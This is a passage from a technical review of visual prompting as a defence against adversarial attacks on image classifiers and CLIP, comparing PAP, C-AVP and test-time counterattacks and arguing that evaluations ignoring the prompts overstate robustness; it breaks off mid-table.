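PAP's standard training does not require this kind of protection, though. A filter that only disrupts precomputed perturbations would also lower the training loss, without necessarily limiting what an attacker can achieve.

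### Results under prompt-unaware attack

Xu and colleagues tested PAP on a normally trained ResNet18 with CIFAR-10. They attacked the frozen classifier with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. In the main comparison, they apparently chose each defence's prompt from the classifier's first prediction. They then repeated the comparison with C-AVP's rule, which tries every prompt. The results are in per cent.

| Defence | Standard, first prediction | AutoAttack, first prediction | Standard, every prompt | AutoAttack, every prompt |
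|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.83 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 94.50 | 0.44 | 56.80 | 7.54 |
| C-AVP | 92.67 | 0.61 | 52.17 | 32.26 |
| PAP | 87.12 | 37.34 | 86.59 | 38.33 |

C-AVP gains robustness only by giving up more than 40 points of standard accuracy, whereas PAP does about equally well with either rule. By the calculation used for U-AVP, PAP improves overall accuracy once more than about 17% of images are attacked, provided that the attacker ignores the prompts. (With attacks aimed through retrained prompts, robust accuracy fell to 17.64%.)

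PAP did far worse on Tiny-ImageNet. On a WideResNet28-10, a wider and deeper network than ResNet18, it lowered standard accuracy from 66.62% to 57.30% and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 5.33%. At those rates, PAP would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 64% of images were attacked.

PAP looks strongest against C&W and DDN, at 80.27% and 66.22% on CIFAR-10. These attacks change an image as little as possible, so they tend to leave it just on the wrong side of a decision boundary. Almost any later change has a good chance of moving it back.

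### How much the class-wise prompts add

AutoAttack made the frozen ResNet18 misclassify every test image, so every image that PAP classified correctly (37.34%) had received the wrong class's prompt. This raises the question of whether the classes matter at all.

Xu and colleagues also trained a universal version, with one phase prompt and one amplitude prompt for all images. It reached a standard accuracy of 87.54% and a robust accuracy of 31.81%, so separate prompts for each class add only 5.5 points of robust accuracy. Part of that gain may come from the mismatch loss, which doesn't apply when all images share one prompt. On an adversarially trained ResNet18, the difference between the two versions was 0.39 points. Changing the phase accounts for far more of PAP's gain than having a prompt for each class.

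The prompts do not seem to depend much on the classifier either. Xu and colleagues moved the prompts trained on ResNet18 to a WideResNet28-10, where robust accuracy was 41.81%, higher than on the original network. It was 34.28% on VGG19, an older convolutional design, but only 10.13% on a Swin Transformer. With C-AVP's prompts, the WideResNet's standard accuracy was 10.24%, no better than giving every image the same label. PAP's phase prompts seem more likely to act as a general filter that disrupts perturbations made without them than to steer images into one classifier's safe regions. Prompts tied to one classifier in that way would probably not transfer so well. The filter explanation is also supported by the effect of Gaussian blur, which without any prompt raised ResNet18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 25.92%.

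## Does the robustness survive an attacker who knows the prompts?

PAP's 37.34% robust accuracy and C-AVP's 32.26% in the retest by Xu and colleagues both come from attacks that did not account for the prompts. When the same researchers attacked through the prompts, C-AVP's accuracy fell to 0.01%. PAP's fell to 17.64% and was still falling when the attack stopped. The researchers had retrained both defences for this test, so the two sets of figures describe different prompts, but the drops are large enough to lower the robustness one should expect from either method.

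### A small change to the attack

For a pixel prompt, a prompt-unaware attacker takes PGD steps with the gradient of the frozen classifier's loss, $\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)$. A prompt-aware attacker uses this step instead:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}+\delta), y))\big).$$

This takes one extra addition per step. PAP is barely harder to attack. On a normally trained classifier, its phase prompt is a linear filter $K$, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with the prompt in place exactly, as $K^\top \nabla L$ with $\nabla L$ taken at $Kx$.

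A large prompt changes the image so much that the gradients at $x$ and $x+\delta$ may differ greatly. A perturbation computed at $x$ can then be nearly harmless at $x+\delta$, even if another perturbation of the same size would do great damage there. The prompt-unaware test computes perturbations only at $x$, so it doesn't include a search for more damaging ones at $x+\delta$.

That test would still measure the real risk if attackers could get the classifier but not the prompts. This is roughly the case when an owner downloads a public model and keeps the prompts private. The owner is still not safe, because prompts can leak, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could also train similar prompts on the same public data and use them to design the attack. PAP's prompts work on networks other than the one they were trained on, which suggests that the attacker's prompts might be a good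 substitute.

An attacker who knows the prompts can also run the prompt-unaware attack, so the robust accuracy measured with that attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the prompts.

### What C-AVP's original test attacked

Chen and colleagues' phrase "against the victim model" most naturally means that, in testing, they attacked the frozen classifier first and added the prompts afterwards. But their training attacks pass through the prompts, and they may have tested the same way.

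The retest suggests that the original attacks on C-AVP were prompt-unaware too. With its own selection rule, C-AVP had a robust accuracy of 32.26% under prompt-unaware AutoAttack, close to the 33.63% to 34.75% that Chen and colleagues had reported under PGD, and its standard accuracy was also similar. However, two different attacks could give similar figures by chance.

The 0.61% in Xu and colleagues' main comparison comes from choosing the prompt by first prediction. C-AVP was not designed for that rule, so the 32.26% is the fairer prompt-unaware result.

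### The prompt-aware retest

For their prompt-aware attack, Xu and colleagues searched for the change η that maximises

$$L\big(f(P_y(x+\eta)),\,y\big), \qquad \|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $P_y$ applies the prompts of the image's true class $y$. They retrained PAP, C-AVP and Huang and colleagues' frequency prompts against ten steps of this attack, then tested them with 20 and 40 steps. The table gives the results in per cent for the normally trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

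| Retrained defence | Standard accuracy | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 94.35 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| C-AVP | 77.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PAP | 90.44 | 27.95 | 17.64 |

PAP's accuracy fell by more than ten points when the attack went from 20 steps to 40. Ten steps of PGD had been enough to reduce the undefended network's accuracy to 0%. Whatever slows the attack against PAP, accuracy had not levelled off at 17.64%, where Xu and colleagues ended their longest reported run.

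PAP would be a reasonable tradeoff if its robust accuracy stayed at 17.64% under a longer attack. It lowers standard accuracy by 4.4 points, so it would improve overall accuracy once about 20% of images were attacked, nearly the same threshold as for adversarial training. If a longer attack reduced robust accuracy to 5%, the threshold would rise to 47%.

C-AVP's result needs more careful interpretation, because Xu and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method, PAP, than its competitor, C-AVP. Their retrained C-AVP also has a standard accuracy 20 points higher than the original's 57.57%, so it evidently balances standard and robust accuracy differently. The original prompts might do better under the same attack.

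Some set of C-AVP prompts would almost certainly score above 0.01% under attack. A defender who used one of the trigger-like prompts from Chen and colleagues' direct version on every image would score about 10%. The prompts that scored 0.01% kept most of the classifier's standard accuracy but gave no protection against the attack.

Xu and colleagues do not report how PAP's original prompts, which scored 37.34%, perform under a prompt-aware attack. Those prompts would probably do worse than the retrained set.

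### Attacking the selection rule as well

PAP chooses its prompts according to the class that the frozen classifier first predicts, but Xu and colleagues' attack assumes that this first prediction is correct. Suppose the attack changes a cat image in a way that fools the classifier when the cat prompts are applied, but the change also makes the first prediction "dog". PAP then applies the dog prompts, which the attack did not use, and the classifier may correctly predict "cat". This counts as a success for the defence, although a slightly different change might have fooled the classifier.

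A complete attack on PAP would have to deal with the selection and the final answer together. The selection is a discrete choice and gives no useful gradient, but there are only ten classes, so the attacker can try each in turn. For a chosen class $k$, the attacker could maximise

$$L\big(f(P_k(x')),\,y\big) - \mu\,L\big(f(x'),\,k\big).$$

The second term, weighted by μ, steers the first prediction towards $k$, so that the defence picks the prompts the attack was built for. This steering should be fairly easy, because the frozen classifier has no robustness. An image should count as robust only if all ten versions of the attack fail. An alternative that needs less computation is to hold the current selection fixed at each step and take the gradient through the selected prompt. Croce and colleagues used this kind of approximation against closed-loop control, and it was enough to break that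 defence.

C-AVP's own rule is simpler to attack. The ten confidences it compares, $F_i(x) = f_i(x+\delta_i)$, act as the outputs of one larger classifier, and the attacker can run PGD on

$$\max_{k\neq y} F_k(x') - F_y(x').$$

An attacker who knows the prompts can maximise the highest rival class's score minus the true class's score, $F_y$. The defence gives a wrong answer once this difference is positive. Each step of the attack takes ten passes through the network, one with each class's prompt. An attack through the true class's prompt alone lowers $F_y$ but doesn't aim to raise any of the nine rival scores, so it can miss errors that the attack on all ten prompts would find. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report testing against an attack on all ten prompts.

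Attacks that only query the defended system are a useful check because they don't rely on gradients, which the selection rule could obscure. Xu and colleagues ran one such attack, Square Attack, which is one of the four in AutoAttack. PAP scored 61.38% against it, compared with 22.64% for C-AVP. However, they allowed only 200 queries per image, and even the undefended network kept 22.10% accuracy, so the attack was far from finished. They also don't say whether the queries went to the whole defence or to the frozen classifier.

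Croce and colleagues tested a defence that adjusts each image to raise the classifier's confidence in its first prediction. The defence had a reported robust accuracy of 79.2%, but RayS, an attack that sees only the final label, reduced this to 66.6% with a larger budget of 10,000 queries. Under the same attack, the classifier's accuracy without the defence was also 66.6%, so the defence had added no robustness.

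Their recommendations for defences that act at test time amount to running several kinds of attack and judging the defence by the worst result. The tester should transfer attacks from the undefended model, try query attacks, and attack the whole defence using exact or approximate gradients. An attack designed for the defence should be at least as strong as one that ignores it. If it is weaker, the attack is probably flawed.

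### Blur as a control

Xu and colleagues blurred the test images after the attack, with and without prompts, and the results help us judge all the prompt-unaware results. Their results are percentages for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and "hardened" means adversarially trained.

| Change after the attack | Normal: standard | Normal: AutoAttack | Normal: C&W | Hardened: standard | Hardened: AutoAttack | Hardened: C&W |
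|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.22 | 44.94 | 0.84 |
| Blur | 70.57 | 25.92 | 56.79 | 78.55 | 55.51 | 57.78 |
| PAP | 87.12 | 37.34 | 80.27 | 84.34 | 52.31 | 66.66 |
| Both | 67.83 | 46.57 | 65.38 | 77.01 | 57.41 | 64.57 |

Gaussian blur has no learned values and does not depend on the classifier. In this test, adding it lets a network with no robustness withstand AutoAttack on a quarter of all images, and it helps the hardened network more than PAP does. These results do not show real robustness, because blur is a fixed linear filter and an attacker who expects it can compute gradients through it.

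The blur experiment was meant to answer a different question. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether PAP works merely by blurring edges, and they concluded that it does not, because PAP still helps on blurred images. That much seems fair, and PAP also costs the normal network far less standard accuracy. But two filters that disrupt precomputed perturbations in different ways would also add to each other's effect. (C-AVP's prompts, chosen by first prediction, added nothing to blur: 25.75% against 25.92% for blur alone.)

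The C&W column is the least informative. The attack's confidence setting controls how far past the decision boundary an adversarial example must lie. Xu and colleagues set it to zero, so the attack can stop as soon as it crosses the boundary.

In the linear cat and dog classifier, for example, a cat scores +0.20, and an attack at the full limit of 8/255 lowers that to −0.11. A later change to the image has to remove more than a third of the attack's effect to bring the score back above zero. A minimum-size attack would stop at, say, −0.001, and removing 1% of its effect would undo it. Blur, which averages neighbouring pixels, easily removes that much from most perturbations.

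The exceptions are changes that push the image further towards the wrong class. C-AVP scored only 1.93% against C&W on the normal network when the first prediction determined the prompt, presumably because the attack made that prediction wrong and the matching prompt then reinforced it. With its own selection rule, C-AVP scored 46.78%.

Xu and colleagues also give no size limit for C&W or for DDN, the other minimum-size attack they used. Without a limit, an attacker can change almost any classifier's answer, so the useful measurement is how much the image had to change. The hardened network's 0.84% is therefore weaker evidence against adversarial training than it looks.

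### Prompts on classifiers that are already robust

Xu and colleagues added prompts to classifiers that had already been trained adversarially. They tested standard adversarial training and two variants: TRADES, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and MART, which gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong. The table gives accuracy under prompt-unaware AutoAttack, in per cent, for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet28-10 on Tiny-ImageNet.

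| Dataset and training | No prompt | Huang and colleagues | C-AVP | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 44.94 | 51.50 | 45.79 | 52.31 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.98 | 52.87 | 49.44 | 54.36 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.95 | 52.60 | 47.25 | 53.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, standard | 18.29 | 22.93 | 19.82 | 23.44 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES | 17.87 | 21.64 | 19.15 | 22.73 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MART | 19.18 | 22.80 | 20.66 | 23.74 |

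PAP raises robust accuracy by 4.6 to 7.4 points and changes standard accuracy by less than one point. C-AVP raises robust accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Huang and colleagues' prompts do nearly as well as PAP but lower standard accuracy by six or seven points.

Croce and colleagues' case studies give a reason to doubt these modest gains, even though they look dependable, because several test-time defences on adversarially trained classifiers had shown gains of the same size. SODEF, by Kang and colleagues (2021), adds a layer based on a differential equation. Hwang and colleagues' AID-purifier (2021) adjusts each image until a second network no longer flags it as attacked. Mao and colleagues (2021) adjust each image until altered copies of it have similar internal features. The results below are for CIFAR-10, in per cent.

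| Defence | Robust accuracy without it | Attack computed without it | Croce and colleagues' strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| AID-purifier | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| Mao and colleagues | 59.4 | 67.0 | 58.4 |

Each defence appeared to add about seven points but actually left the classifier slightly or clearly weaker than before. PAP's apparent gain on the adversarially trained ResNet18 was 7.4 points.

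Part of the illusion of robustness comes from how AutoAttack reports its results. By default, it returns the original image when the classifier already gets that image wrong or when the attack fails. This doesn't matter when testing the classifier that was attacked, but if the images are then passed to a different system, many of them contain no attack. For SODEF, keeping the failed attempts and using a version of PGD that aims for a high loss lowered the score from 60.9% to 52.2%, even though the attack was still computed without the added layer.

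Xu and colleagues do not say whether they changed this default. If they kept it, about 61% of the "attacked" images that reached PAP for the adversarially trained ResNet18 were clean, because that network misclassified 15.78% of the images before the attack and withstood the attack on another 44.94%. The default matters much less for the normally trained network, since AutoAttack succeeded on every image that the network had classified correctly. Even there, AutoAttack only has to get an image misclassified, so a later change can undo its results more easily.

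The results are weaker when the attacker knows the prompts. With retrained prompts on the adversarially trained ResNet18, PAP scored 47.04% under a 40-step attack, C-AVP scored 45.08% and Huang and colleagues' prompts scored 32.22%. PAP had scored 47.94% at 20 steps, so the attack had nearly converged this time.

Xu and colleagues do not give the same network's accuracy without prompts under the same attack, which is needed to interpret these figures. That accuracy is probably somewhat higher than the 44.94% left by AutoAttack, because ordinary PGD is normally weaker. C-AVP's 45.08% would then be no gain, or a small loss. Their earlier trial of restoring the original amplitudes or phases gives a hint about PAP. There they report 46.82% for an adversarially trained classifier under an attack they do not name. If that was PGD on the same network, PAP's gain is 0.2 points, which is less than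 the variation of up to 0.6 points that they leave out of several tables as too small to report.

The clearest warning comes from Huang and colleagues' prompts, which appeared to raise the network's robust accuracy by 6.6 points when the attack did not account for them. Under the prompt-aware attack, the retrained version scored more than 12 points below the network's accuracy against AutoAttack without prompts. Adding the prompts would therefore have made a robust classifier considerably easier to fool.

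The conference version of the PAP paper, *Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting for Enhancing Adversarial Robustness*, came out in July 2025. No independent retest of PAP or C-AVP seems to have followed, so the only results for either method against an attacker who knows the prompts come from PAP's developers.

### The same problem with token prompts

In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with prompts that are learned tokens rather than pixels. When they trained such prompts with existing adversarial training methods, the results looked robust under conventional attacks, but robust accuracy fell to about 1% when the attacker included the prompt in each gradient step. This happens because, as their plot shows, the loss for conventionally trained prompts hardly rises in the direction that the usual PGD attack chooses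 but climbs steeply in the direction that the prompt-aware attack finds.

The usual attack fails because it takes the gradient of the model without the prompt. Eskandar and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation, but that term refers to defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients, and their own attack shows that the prompted model's gradient is useful.

ADAPT addresses this by computing every training attack through the current prompt. It reaches a robust accuracy of about 40%, which the ADAPT paper describes as competitive with retraining the whole model, while training about 1% as many parameters. This is much higher than C-AVP or PAP reached on normally trained networks, but ADAPT also changes more of the model. It trains the layer that turns image patches into tokens and the final classification layer, and it inserts prompt tokens at every layer in between.

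Eskandar and colleagues found that inserting tokens at every layer gave much more robustness than inserting them only at the input, even with the same number of trained values. They suspect that input tokens only change what the non-robust network receives, while tokens at every layer change how it computes its features. A pixel prompt also changes only the network's input, and training it against a prompt-aware attack does not remove this limit.

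## Do adversarially trained pixel prompts help CLIP?

Pixel prompts have made CLIP slightly more robust, but only when its image encoder was already adversarially trained. Learned text prompts improve robustness much more on the same encoder. Neither kind of prompt works on ordinary CLIP. Only one input change seems to work there, and it has not been tested against attacks designed to account for it.

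### Class names in place of a label mapping

CLIP consists of an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which each turn their input into a vector. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and its caption give vectors that point in similar directions. To classify photographs, the user writes a description $t_j$ for each class, usually "a photo of a" followed by the class name. CLIP computes the similarity

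$$s_j=\frac{f(x)^\top g(t_j)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_j)\|}$$

for every class and picks the highest. Class names therefore do the job that a label mapping does in input reprogramming. Someone who wants to sort pets into 37 breeds writes 37 descriptions, and nobody has to decide which ImageNet class should stand for which breed.

The descriptions also act as CLIP's last layer. If $v_j$ is the text vector $g(t_j)$ scaled to length 1, class $i$ beats class $j$ when

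$$f(x)^\top(v_i-v_j)>0 .$$

This is a linear rule whose weights come from the text, so changing the words changes the weights. A pixel prompt can only change $f(x)$.

### Token prompts and retrained weights

In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) adapted CLIP on a small set of training data and measured whether the resulting robustness carried over to other datasets. Their method, TeCoA, computes the adversarial training loss using class probabilities from CLIP's image-text similarities, so training pulls the vector of each attacked image towards the text vector of its true class.

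"Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models" compares two ways of adapting CLIP, visual prompt tuning and retraining the weights. Prompts did better when the training loss didn't use text, and retraining did better when it did. The paper's approach raised average robust accuracy on ImageNet and 15 other datasets by more than 31 points over unadapted CLIP, against attacks with ε = 1/255.

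One likely reason for the reversal is that retraining can destroy the match between images and descriptions that CLIP depends on. Prompts do less damage because they change less of the model. But when the loss preserves the match, retraining's ability to change more of the model becomes an advantage.

Since "visual prompt tuning" normally refers to tokens, this result shouldn't be counted as evidence for pixel patterns.

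### A pixel prompt on a hardened encoder

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested pixel prompts directly in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*. They froze CLIP image encoders already trained with TeCoA and compared several small additions, including Chen and colleagues' universal prompt, on 11 datasets. They left out the class-wise prompts, which generalised poorly to CLIP and these datasets.

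They were mainly interested in learned text prompts, which replace "a photo of a" with up to 16 vectors that training can adjust freely, so the vectors need not match words in any language. The vectors may be the same for all classes or different for each. Another baseline discards the text encoder and trains a new linear layer on the image vectors.

The table gives the average accuracy (%) for each method after training on all the available images (100 per class for ImageNet). The test attack was PGD with 100 steps.

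| Addition to the hardened encoder | Standard, ε = 1/255 | Robust, ε = 1/255 | Standard, ε = 4/255 | Robust, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten text prompts | 45.2 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 10.3 |
| Universal pixel prompt | 50.6 | 39.0 | 34.4 | 13.1 |
| New linear layer | 71.1 | 56.9 | 54.9 | 27.5 |
| Learned text, shared | 70.9 | 54.3 | 54.9 | 24.8 |
| Learned text, per class | 73.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 27.0 |

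The pixel prompt raised both standard and robust accuracy, whereas U-AVP lost most of its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the pixel prompt improved robust accuracy much less than text prompts learned separately for each class did, by 6.9 points against 25.0 at the smaller perturbation limit and 2.8 against 16.7 at the larger. With one training image per class, it did slightly worse than the handwritten prompts (31.6% against 32.1% at ε = 1/255), while text prompts shared across classes reached 35.1%.

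Much of the text prompts' advantage comes from learning the task. An image that CLIP misclassifies without an attack can't count as robust, so when a method raises standard accuracy by 28 points, far more images can. The new linear layer benefits in the same way. Both methods change the weights that separate the classes, which a pixel prompt cannot do.

Adding the pixel prompt to shared text prompts raised robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 from 24.8% to 25.3% and lowered standard accuracy from 54.9% to 54.2%. Li and colleagues call the two methods complementary, which is fair, but the gain in robust accuracy is only half a percentage point.

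The pixel prompt transfers to new datasets. Li and colleagues trained it on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 and tested it on the other ten datasets, where average robust accuracy rose from 10.4% to 11.2% and standard accuracy stayed at 31.4%. A single learned "word" of text reached 12.1% robust accuracy and 32.5% standard accuracy. The new linear layer cannot be tested this way because it has outputs only for the classes it was trained on.

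The baseline's results are harder to interpret because two details of its prompt conflict. Li and colleagues describe the prompt as padding of size 52, chosen to match the 8,192 values (16 × 512) in their shared text prompt. Bahng and colleagues' formula gives 107,328 values for a border 52 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 image, which would cover about 71% of the picture, while a 52 × 52 square has 8,112 values. Either the prompt was a square patch, or it was about 13 times as large as intended and hid most of the photograph.

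The training attacks also differed. Chen and colleagues computed them through the current prompt, while Li and colleagues computed them independently of the pixel prompt. When Li and colleagues trained shared text prompts, robust accuracy was 12.3% with attacks computed using a fixed handwritten prompt and 20.2% with attacks computed using the prompt as it changed. Computing attacks independently of the pixel prompt may have limited its robustness in the same way.

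### Why these figures don't compare with CIFAR-10

The pixel prompt's 39.0% on CLIP can't be meaningfully compared with the 34.75% that Chen and colleagues reported for C-AVP, because the attacker could change each colour value by one step out of 255 in the first experiment and by eight in the second. Even a smaller difference in this limit can greatly change the result. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) reported that the same CLIP encoder, with TeCoA training at 1/255, had an average robust accuracy of 26.5% when the attacker was limited to 1/255 and 6.5% when the limit was 4/255.

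The tasks also differ. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and tiny images, while the CLIP averages include both a ten-class set of satellite photographs and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The two halves of the table above also come from different encoders, and training against larger perturbations lowers standard accuracy more. Only comparisons between methods on the same encoder at the same ε are safe.

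### Attacks that use the model's own words

An attacker needs a text prompt to compute the loss for CLIP, and it may differ from the user's. Li and colleagues tested every pairing of six prompts, four of them sensible and two made of random letters or digits. For five of the six prompts the model used, the attack was strongest when the attacker used the same one. For the sixth, another prompt was stronger by only 0.06 points. Attacking with a different prompt overstated the model's robustness by up to 3.3 points.

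The difference is much larger for learned prompts. With text prompts shared across classes, robust accuracy was 24.8% when the attack used the same prompts and at least 35.3% when it used any of the six others. With prompts learned per class, the figures were 27.1% and at least 42.0%. This is because the text prompts determine the classifier's last layer, as the equation for CLIP's decision shows, so an attack that uses different prompts is aimed at a different classifier.

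Li and colleagues therefore used the model's own text prompt for the attacks in all their main tests, which is the text equivalent of a prompt-aware attack. They also ran AutoAttack, which lowered robust accuracy to 22.5% for the per-class prompts and 8.6% for handwritten prompts, so most of the gain remained. They report no such checks for the pixel prompt, and they say which words the test attacks used but not whether the gradient passed through the added pixels. If it did not, the 39.0% is an upper limit, as with the prompt-unaware results on CIFAR-10.

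### A change computed for each image

All of these gains depend on the hardened encoder. On ordinary CLIP, Li and colleagues found that learned text prompts gave no improvement or collapsed during training, and that the pixel prompt and the new linear layer could not effectively raise robustness either. They think this is because these methods adjust far fewer parameters than the encoders contain.

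Xing and colleagues propose a defence for ordinary CLIP that needs no training. Their "test-time counterattack" uses PGD, a method also used to make attacks, to alter each incoming image so that its vector moves away from where an attacker may have put it. They found that adding a little random noise to an image moved its vector less if the image had been attacked than if it was clean. The defence relies on this effect, which they call false stability.

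The defender handles each image $x$ as follows.

1. Compute the image's vector $f(x)$, which serves as an anchor.
2. Add random noise $\delta^0$ of at most 4/255 per colour value and measure how far the vector moves, relative to its length:

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+\delta^0)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

3. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise still in place.
4. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that increase the distance between $f(x+\delta)$ and the anchor, keeping δ within 4/255. This needs no label.
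5. Average the noise and the results of the two steps, with weights of about 2%, 12% and 87%, add this average to the image, and classify it.

Xing and colleagues give an incomplete explanation of false stability. They argue that PGD follows the directions in which the encoder responds most strongly, and that random noise has little component along them. If $J$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each input value, the expected squared movement is about $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$, where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of all the squared derivatives. A strong response in one direction increases this sum. Attacked images can move less only if the sum is smaller at those images, and their argument includes no reason why it would be. The measurements on 100 images from each of 16 datasets are better evidence for the effect.

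The next table gives average accuracy (%) on the 16 datasets under ten-step PGD. For ε = 4/255, Xing and colleagues increased the counterattack from two steps to five. They trained the TeCoA encoders on TinyImageNet with the same ε as in the test.

| Defence | Standard, ε = 1/255 | Robust, ε = 1/255 | Standard, ε = 4/255 | Robust, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 2.7 | 61.5 | 0.1 |
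| Random noise | 61.6 | 3.9 | 61.6 | 0.1 |
| Flips and crops, combined | 61.8 | 33.3 | 61.8 | 7.8 |
| Counterattack | 59.8 | 39.2 | 56.0 | 20.6 |
| TeCoA training | 40.3 | 26.5 | 35.6 | 10.0 |

At the smaller limit, the counterattack lowers standard accuracy by less than two points on average, but by much more on ImageNet, where it fell from 59.7% to 49.4%, and to 34.0% with five steps. Noise alone left it at 59.3%, so the noise test must have wrongly flagged many clean ImageNet photographs as attacked.

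The average gain also includes PCAM, a dataset on which CLIP does about as well as random guessing. The task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains cancer, and CLIP is right on 52% of unattacked samples and, with the counterattack, 53% of attacked ones. Excluding PCAM lowers the average gain at ε = 1/255 only slightly, from 36.5 points to 35.4.

Xing and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but give no timings, so the estimates here count passes through the model. An efficient implementation would need two forward passes for an image that clears the noise test, and four forward and two backward passes for one that does not. The five-step version would raise the latter to seven forward and five backward passes. A universal prompt only has to be added to the image before the usual single forward pass.

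### An attacker who expects the counterattack

In all of these tests, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not that the defender would change the image. TeCoA adds no step at test time, so its 26.5% comes from attacks on the complete model. The counterattack's 39.2% comes from attacks on the model without the counterattack, so the two figures don't show which defence is safer.

Xing and colleagues do write out an attack for someone who knows the defence. The attacker approximates the counterattack by a single step of size η and maximises the loss after it:

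$$L\Big(f\big(x'+\delta^0+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\|f(x'+\delta^0)-f(x')\|\big),\,y\Big).$$

They say this may break the defence, but report no results for it. Robust accuracy against an informed attacker is therefore unknown, and similar defences have a poor record. Croce and colleagues had already broken several defences that adjust each image at test time.

The defender counterattacks only when τ is below 0.2, so it may be easier for an attacker to look for a perturbation that fools CLIP and also keeps the image sensitive to noise. The defender would then add only noise. Xing and colleagues' results indicate how low robust accuracy could fall. It averaged 4.6% when they lowered the threshold to 0.05, so that the counterattack rarely started. Whether an attacker can reliably meet both conditions within ε = 1/255 is an open question.

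### Is the universal prompt or the frozen encoder to blame?

The controls do not support concluding from these results that one prompt for all images fails and a change made for each image succeeds. Random noise is different for every image, and it does almost nothing. Flips and crops follow the same recipe for every image, and they reach 33.3% at ε = 1/255 (though with a standard deviation of four points between runs). So against an attacker who ignores the defence, fitting the change to the image is neither sufficient nor necessary. It may matter more that flips and crops rearrange the attacker's perturbation, whereas an added pattern leaves it intact.

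Li and colleagues' results suggest that the frozen encoder caused the failures on ordinary CLIP. Text prompts and a new linear layer also failed there, even though they are not pixel patterns and do not share the theoretical limits of a fixed change to the input. All three methods worked to some degree once the encoder was robust. None of them can change how the encoder turns an attacked image into a vector.

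This evidence is indirect. The decisive experiment would compare a universal prompt with a change computed for each image, using the same ordinary encoder and testing both against attackers who know the defence. If the per-image change kept substantial robust accuracy, the frozen weights could not be the main obstacle. Until someone runs that experiment, the frozen encoder is the better-supported explanation on CLIP, and the universal prompt's small capacity probably adds to the problem.

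### Evaluations in 2026

Recent work on CLIP mostly studies defences other than pixel prompts. The baselines that *AGFT* (2026) describes, including TeCoA, all retrain weights. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) also retrains the encoder. At ε = 1/255, it reports a mean robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE, an earlier method that trains without labels. It also tries visual prompt tuning to save computation, but with tokens rather than pixel prompts.

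The number of test-time defences has also grown. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) follow up on *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. Other methods adjust learned prompts at test time. *TAPT* (2024) fits a prompt to each input, and *TAME* (2026) mixes several "expert" prompts according to the input.

*TAME* reports the highest average robust accuracy on 11 datasets under all four of its attacks, including AutoAttack. Prompts fixed after training did much worse on datasets they had not seen. One such method averaged 17.2% and 11.0% under AutoAttack on two versions of CLIP. *TAME* concludes that prompts trained on a fixed set of data are not enough when both tasks and attacks vary. These results suggest that the problem is keeping the prompt fixed, but only if the attacks on *TAME* accounted for how it chooses its prompts. An attack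 that ignored this step would overstate the robustness of *TAME*, as it does for the counterattack.

These comparisons do not appear to include pixel prompts, though some 2026 evaluations may. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists trained visual prompts among the defences that keep CLIP's encoders frozen. But the latest robust accuracy for an adversarially trained pixel prompt on CLIP seems to be the figure Li and colleagues published in 2024 as a baseline for text prompts.

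## How does label mapping affect robustness on a new task?

Unlike CLIP, an ImageNet classifier has a fixed list of 1,000 outputs, and often none of them matches a class of the new task. Reusing the classifier requires a label mapping, and the choice of mapping affects both how many images the classifier gets right and how easily an attacker can change those correct answers. Nearly all the evidence on attacks comes from one study, whose measure of robustness can make the better mapping look worse.

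### Three ways to choose the mapping

*Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2022) compares three label mappings. All three are one-to-one, so no two new classes share a source class. Four of the paper's five researchers also worked on U-AVP.

Random mapping selects the source classes without using any images. In practice, researchers often take the first classes on the ImageNet list, as in the 2018 reprogramming experiments.

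Frequency-based mapping runs the source model on the training images of each new class before any prompt training, with a blank frame around each image. The new class $y$ then gets the source class $s$ that the model predicts most often:

$$m(y)=\arg\max_{s}\;\Pr\{\text{the model's top class for } x \text{ is } s \mid x \text{ belongs to class } y\}.$$

Because the prompt changes what the model predicts, iterative mapping repeats this count with the current prompt at the start of every epoch, then trains the prompt for the new mapping.

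In the invented example below, the new task is to classify three kinds of flower. For each kind, the table shows how many of 100 photographs the source model assigns to each source class.

| Flower | Orange | Cardoon | Daisy | Hen | All others |
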